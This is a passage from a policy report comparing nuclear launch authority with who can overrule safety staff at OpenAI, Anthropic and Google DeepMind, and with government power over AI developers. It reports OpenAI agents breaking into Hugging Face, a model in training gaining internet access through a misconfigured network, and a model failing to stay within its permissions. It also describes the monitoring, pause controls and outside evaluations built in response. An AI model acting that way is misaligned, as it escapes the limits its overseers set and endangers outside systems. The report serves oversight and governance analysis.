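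On Wellerstein's understanding, China requires the heads of two committees to approve a launch, but the country's leader heads both, so the rule no longer ensures that a second person agrees. Israel may have dealt with this problem. It reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, and when one person holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role in the decision. An American rule would need a similar provision in case a president left the attorney general's post to an aide or gave one loyal official two of the required posts.

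### The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act

The main concurrence proposal in the current Congress, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), is narrower than the 2021 letter. Representative Scott Peters introduced it in May 2025. It would forbid spending money on a nuclear first strike unless the president had decided that the strike was in the country's best interests and the defence secretary had certified that the decision was "valid and legal". No more than seven days before the strike, the secretary would send the certificate to five House and Senate leaders, who would have no power to object.

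If the secretary refused to sign, the strike would be illegal. The bill does not name a substitute who could sign if the secretary could not be reached, and it does not stop the president from dismissing a secretary who refused. The certificate could be up to a week old, so a president could use it after the crisis that prompted it had changed completely.

The bill waives the certificate in a declared war, in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, and when warning systems have detected a missile on course for American or allied territory. These exceptions avoid the first-use bill's difficulty with missing officials, because the president could retaliate even if the secretary was dead. Launch on warning would also remain legal.

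But the missile exception is very broad, because it covers "a missile" without requiring that it carry a nuclear warhead. Read literally, it would let the president use nuclear weapons first, without a certificate, if a single conventional missile were heading for an airbase in Turkey, a NATO member. The sponsors presumably meant a nuclear attack, and a few extra words would make that clear.

The exception for replying to a nuclear attack leaves open Wellerstein's 2019 question of whether the president would have a "blank check" if terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in an American city. Under this bill, the defence secretary would have no say in whether the evidence pointed to the country the president wanted to attack. That judgement is often made slowly and from uncertain intelligence, and a second person could improve it as much as they could improve a decision to strike first.

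Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, argued for the bill again during the war with Iran. He said it would prevent an impulsive first strike without weakening the country's defence, and acknowledged the complaint that it would tie the president's hands. Its limits are fairly loose, but it would have required the certificate for an unprovoked nuclear strike on Iran, because Congress never declared war on that country. FastDemocracy's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on the day Peters introduced it. It will lapse with the others in January 2027.

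### The case for leaving sole authority alone

Knight-Boyle reviewed these options and could not recommend any. If a second official died, disappeared or disagreed with the president, she writes, the United States "could be left unable to act" in an attack. The law might not survive a court challenge. She also considers a co-signer appointed by the president a poor check, giving the example of Pete Hegseth, then defence secretary.

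She also considered ways to give the president more time, which would make it easier to consult others even about retaliation. William Perry and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. He also expects that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first would be tempted to fire. Peter Feaver suggests building missile defences good enough to let a president wait. Knight-Boyle replies that Russia and China could overwhelm those defences by building more missiles.

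She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. She means this as a criticism of the weapons, not as praise for the system. But her most serious objection, that the country could be unable to answer an attack, does not apply to a rule that covers only first use and has a workable exception for attacks. Her objections about the Constitution and about appointees are stronger, though they partly conflict. The more easily a president can replace the co-signer, the less the rule interferes with presidential power and the less protection it gives. Congress could try to protect the co-signer from dismissal, but that would make the rule harder to defend against a constitutional challenge.

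A president could avoid much of that fight by adopting a concurrence rule voluntarily, as Betts and Waxman would prefer. Knight-Boyle doubts that any president will, and a successor could cancel it. The rule might still be worth having. Weaver was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad on a quiet day, but he saw little protection against one who behaved erratically during a war. In that case, even a revocable rule would force the president to revoke it before ordering a launch, in front of the people who would have to carry out the order.

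## Who can overrule safety staff at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a new AI model much as a president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers study the question and make a recommendation, which he can reject. But the board of directors can reverse his decision or dismiss him. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was reinstated within five days.

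### From test results to a release

OpenAI published its first rules for these decisions a month after that episode. The rules let the chief executive override the company's safety group and gave the board final authority, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps the same order of authority.

Under the framework, staff test each new frontier model for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level of any ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while still in development.

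The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

The committee has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. The framework states that the committee cannot "filibuster". In this report's terms, the safety authority has no veto, and the director has removal power over it.

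OpenAI's board is the check on the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee became independent of management in September 2024, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Jay Peters reported in The Verge that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. But company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, so some of its information comes from the people whose decisions it reviews.

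Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one safety official a larger formal role. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write a regular Risk Report on the company's models, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.

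If the chief executive and the officer must both agree, this is a concurrence rule, and the officer has a veto. But the policy does not specify what happens when they disagree or protect the officer from dismissal, so a chief executive might get past a refusal as Nixon did in the Saturday Night Massacre.

Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already creating the danger.

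Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives less detail. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response to a dangerous capability. A council that withholds approval should therefore stop the release, but that version does not specify whether the chief executive can overrule the councils.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
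|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Testing staff | Internal experts | Testing staff |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts, with comments from separate reviewers | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate councils |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Not specified, though the board and Trust must approve some reports in advance | Not specified |
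| Who learns of it | Board committee; employees can request a summary | Board, Trust and most staff; the public gets a redacted report | Governments, if the risk to the public is serious |
| Who can change the rule | Leadership, on the safety group's advice, unless the board reverses it | Board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Not specified |

Much also depends on who decides whether a rule applies. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling out this threshold was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage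 anyway. A less careful company could have made the same determination without publishing a report.

### A Critical model under the old rules

OpenAI had to apply its rules to a harder case that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

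In this situation, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. Instead, it described the safeguards in a series of posts and began releasing a version of Astra in September. This may well satisfy the rule, because the framework left OpenAI to write the standard. But the company set the standard for Astra after seeing what Astra could do.

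On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

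No new edition of the framework seems to have appeared by mid-November, so the 2025 decision rules apparently still stand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" could just be loose drafting, but read literally, it gives the group a smaller role than the 2025 framework does, under which the group reviews every covered deployment.

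Outsiders cannot be sure who does the testing either. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The board that dismissed its director

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled the company. The members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and four others. Investors had no seats. On Friday 17 November the four others dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

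Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return. The board negotiated with him over the weekend but then named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

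On 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and D'Angelo later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

Only weak evidence supports accounts of the episode as a fight over safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The summary also said that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats under the settlement that brought him back.

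Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the reason the board mistrusted him. But nobody has identified a training run or release that the board refused and Altman pushed through, so this was not an override.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so, but it could not enforce the decision. A president's launch order needs only a few officers to carry it out, and they have sworn to obey lawful orders. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had to keep hundreds of employees who could immediately get jobs at Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion.

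Blocking a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees might accept it, particularly if the board explained its reasons better than it did in 2023. But if the chief executive refused to accept the board's decision, the directors' last resort would be to dismiss him, and the failure of the 2023 dismissal might make them reluctant to try.

### Anthropic changes its pause commitment

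A company can also avoid overruling its safety staff by changing the rule they would have enforced. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic said in 2023 that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in a passage included in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

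Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards for advanced AI are in the second category, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally.

Anthropic argued in the policy that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

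The argument is reasonable. A developer that stops alone does not remove the risk from its competitors' models, and it may lose influence over them. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so if all of them accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic evidently saw this problem, because it kept some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its serious competitors have strong protections, it promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

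These promises resemble NATO's promise to consult "if time permits". Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and the promise lapses once it no longer believes it does. In a close race, neither condition may ever hold. In April, version 3.1 made explicit the company's existing freedom to pause whenever it thinks fit. A safety officer can still argue for a pause, but in most circumstances can no longer say that the policy requires one.

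There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had invoked the old commitment and been ignored. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps propose changes, and the board must approve them after consultation with the Trust. So the people entitled to make this change made it openly. In practice, the change still partly resembles an override, because Anthropic can now go ahead in a situation where its earlier rule would have stopped it.

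In exchange, the new policy required approval from both the board and the Trust for any decision that relied on competitors' behaviour, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Whether this makes up for the lost commitment depends on how willing the Trust is to refuse approval. One critic in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check. It has more formal powers now than it had then, but there is no public record of it refusing.

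### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused alone within six months of Anthropic's warning about doing so. In July, its agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for long periods, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

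OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced two further measures on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post, says that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger barriers around training and said the company had used its own best models to attack them.

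OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The November post confirms that OpenAI held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These decisions were expensive. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" in its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The decisions are evidence against the view that a company under competitive pressure will never stop. But the training pauses of known length lasted two weeks or less, so they do not settle Anthropic's argument, which was about a developer that stays stopped while its competitors pull ahead.

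It is also unclear whether safety staff forced any of these stops. OpenAI announced them in the company's name, without publishing what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to agree to the stops, since the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company and another attack could have been worse.

A record of stops is weak evidence that safety staff have a veto. If leaders who can overrule their safety staff accept nine out of ten recommendations to stop, each independently, they would accept five in a row about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The public is also more likely to hear about a recommendation that leaders accepted. If they rejected one and nothing went wrong, the release would look ordinary from outside. Only a case in which the leaders wanted to continue and could not would show that the safety staff had a veto.

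OpenAI has given its safety, security and research teams something close to a veto in one kind of emergency. Its monitoring system watches models during training and testing, and pages these teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". They therefore do not have to persuade the chief executive before they act. They also have the technical means to pause, because a central control can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家.

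Like the locks on nuclear weapons, though, these controls mainly guard against problems that start below the leadership. The August post does not say who may restart a paused run, or what happens if the chief executive tells the teams not to pause one. A model that triggers no alarms can still be too dangerous to release, and the leadership decides whether to release it.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the company's reasons a pretext and believed it was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers.

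Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack and studies whether people could lose control of AI. He wrote that managers told him they were firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. They gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said managers had accused him of speaking too much to safety organisations. He denied leaking company secrets.

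OpenAI denies that safety advocacy had anything to do with the firings. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentator's collection of the evidence on thezvi, includes a statement in which the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information". The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. Companies do have to protect their secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

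None of the three is known to have said no to a release and been overruled, so these dismissals are not an override either. They matter because OpenAI's framework depends on its employees, any of whom may ask for a summary of the test results and the safety group's recommendation, and may report a suspected breach of the rules. If the chief executive ignored the group's advice, employees might be the only people outside the leadership and the board to know. The three researchers warned in a letter that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues. Major Hering's removal may also have frightened other missile officers.

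### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators might fear the chief executive less, since he does not employ them. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It also counts the programme towards its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

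Depending on the task, OpenAI will give the evaluators unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary from thezvi that quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI runs on its models late in training, and cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

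The evaluators' access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standard for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

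A more important limit is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could find a flaw in a model without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had objected to its release. Transluce hopes to do a second assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results inform release decisions, which would come closer to addressing this gap.

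The published terms also do not give any evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release, but evaluators can publish. Apollo will write two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

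Anthropic's policy gives its outside reviewers a similar role. Under version 3.0, they receive a lightly redacted Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report. Until then, reviewers may be objecting to a model that people are already using.

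## How a government can overrule an AI developer's safety limits

No statute expressly lets a US president order a private company to release an AI model or remove its safeguards. But the president controls what the government buys and has emergency powers that Congress wrote with factories and weapons in mind. In a single meeting in February 2026, the Trump administration threatened both to ban Anthropic's products and to order the company to supply them.

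### What a president can compel

Contracting is the mildest of these powers. The government can insist on any lawful term and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. The developer then loses the sale, but its safeguards stay in place for every other customer.

The government can make refusal more expensive by banning a developer's products from procurement. Two federal laws let the defence secretary exclude a product from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk", and the exclusion can extend to contractors who use the product in their defence work. Neither law lets the government force a developer to supply anything. The Pentagon can also withdraw the security clearance a company needs for classified work, and judges are reluctant to question that decision.

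The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting the president require a company to accept government orders, and to fill them before anyone else's, when he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". As under the Atomic Energy Act, the president decides whether the need exists. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

No one has tested whether such an order could remove a safeguard from an AI model. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that an unrestricted model is a different product from the one it supplies, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could answer that it wants the same model under a different contract. It could also rewrite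 the rules.

That answer works best when the limit is only a written rule. If the developer has trained the model to refuse certain tasks, the government would be ordering the developer to build something new. An order to release a model to the public would be harder still to defend, because the Act is about supplying the nation's defence.

In the closest precedent, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016, under a different law, telling Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, partly on free-speech grounds. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no court resolved Apple's challenge.

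Export controls could help a safety authority hold a model back, but they cannot be used to force a release. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends advanced chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. Export controls generally exempt published information, so it is unclear whether they could stop a developer from posting its weights openly. A president could still delay a company's licences to pressure it to cooperate on something else.

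### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest public account of the Anthropic dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies largely on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

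Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military was using the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an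 "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

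Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

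Hegseth had carried out the first threat but not the second. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

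There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for either forbidden purpose, though Anthropic would have had no way of knowing. As far as is known, the government went to a supplier who would accept its terms rather than overriding Anthropic's safety judgement, much as a president could appoint another co-signer if the first refused. The result for the public may be similar to that of an override, because the Pentagon and its other suppliers now decide whether to allow the uses Anthropic considered unsafe.

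### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to order every defence contractor to boycott the company.

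The government changed its explanation during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. After the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the government's records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem.

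Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the authority to tell every agency to stop using a company's products. In her March injunction, Lin (2026) also stressed that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other providers. A developer can therefore win protection from punishment and still lose its largest government customer.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to attempt "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the ban under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security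 Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

That Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they had to consider what the company does rather than why. They also rejected the First Amendment claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

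The evidence behind this ruling was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two main items: Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin seems to have examined the same episodes. In her account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

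Katsas had a stronger argument about future risk. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and a buyer cannot easily find them all by inspecting a model. A commander would want to know about such limits before a battle, but that is a reason to test the model or choose another one. The same concern applies to any model trained to refuse requests.

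Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for roughly this reason. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could also use the Act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Since developers make models safer largely by training them to refuse certain requests, the ruling lets the government treat an ordinary safety measure as grounds for a ban.

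Both rulings are in force because they concern different laws. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other agencies can buy from Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline to stop all use of Anthropic's products.

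On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of 20 November, when Morse wrote.

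Meanwhile, the government kept talking to Anthropic, which it had called a threat. In April 2026, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already starting to use it. Anthropic had more influence while it had something the government wanted, as Britain did when the US Air Force needed its airfields.

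### Who should decide what is lawful

The government can defend its position without calling Anthropic a saboteur. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the September ruling, Michael said that no private company would insert its opinions "in the chain of command". Voters elect the president and Congress, which makes the laws that bind the military, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would have to keep track of dozens of private policies during a war.

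Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If so, the company could have delayed a military operation by not answering the call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But requiring a call during an operation to get an exception would be a bad arrangement, even if the company offered it as a concession.

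Still, a supplier that will not sell for a particular purpose withholds only its own product. That is a veto over the government only if nobody else can supply a substitute, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. His argument would be stronger if one developer had a model far ahead of all the others, because a refusal would then bind the armed forces. But the government would also be overruling the people who knew that model best, with no second developer to ask.

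Anthropic's two limits also deserve separate answers. Anthropic has good evidence on the technical question of whether Claude can reliably operate a weapon without supervision. Elected officials have a better claim than Anthropic to decide the political question of whether the government should be able to watch Americans on a scale that lawmakers never anticipated. But the phrase "all lawful uses" leaves that decision to the executive branch rather than Congress. The executive branch would interpret laws that Congress wrote before the technology existed, and a court might not rule on its interpretation for years, if ever.

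The phrase also gives an AI developer little room to refuse. The developer is in much the same position as a missile officer, who may refuse only illegal orders, except that the developer can decline to sign the agreement.

### The White House accord

By mid-September 2026, several AI executives were asking for slower development. Trump rejected new guardrails and wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. American nuclear policy already relies on the president's judgment in much the same way, because the president alone can order a launch.

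On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

These measures could help a board restrain its chief executive. An auditor who finds that managers ignored their own rules gives the directors evidence to act on, which OpenAI's board lacked, or at least did not publish, in 2023. But none of the accord's three main elements restrains the government. If a president pressed a company to release a model that its safety staff had rejected, the auditor could record the objection, and the board committee would have to decide whether to defy the president.

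Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called a Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The accord does not legally bind companies, so it gives Clayton no power to stop a training run or a release. He may have influence through his access to the president, but the president can dismiss him at any time.

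The clearest step under the accord since then has been OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, who cannot stop a release either.

### Whether Congress could protect a regulator

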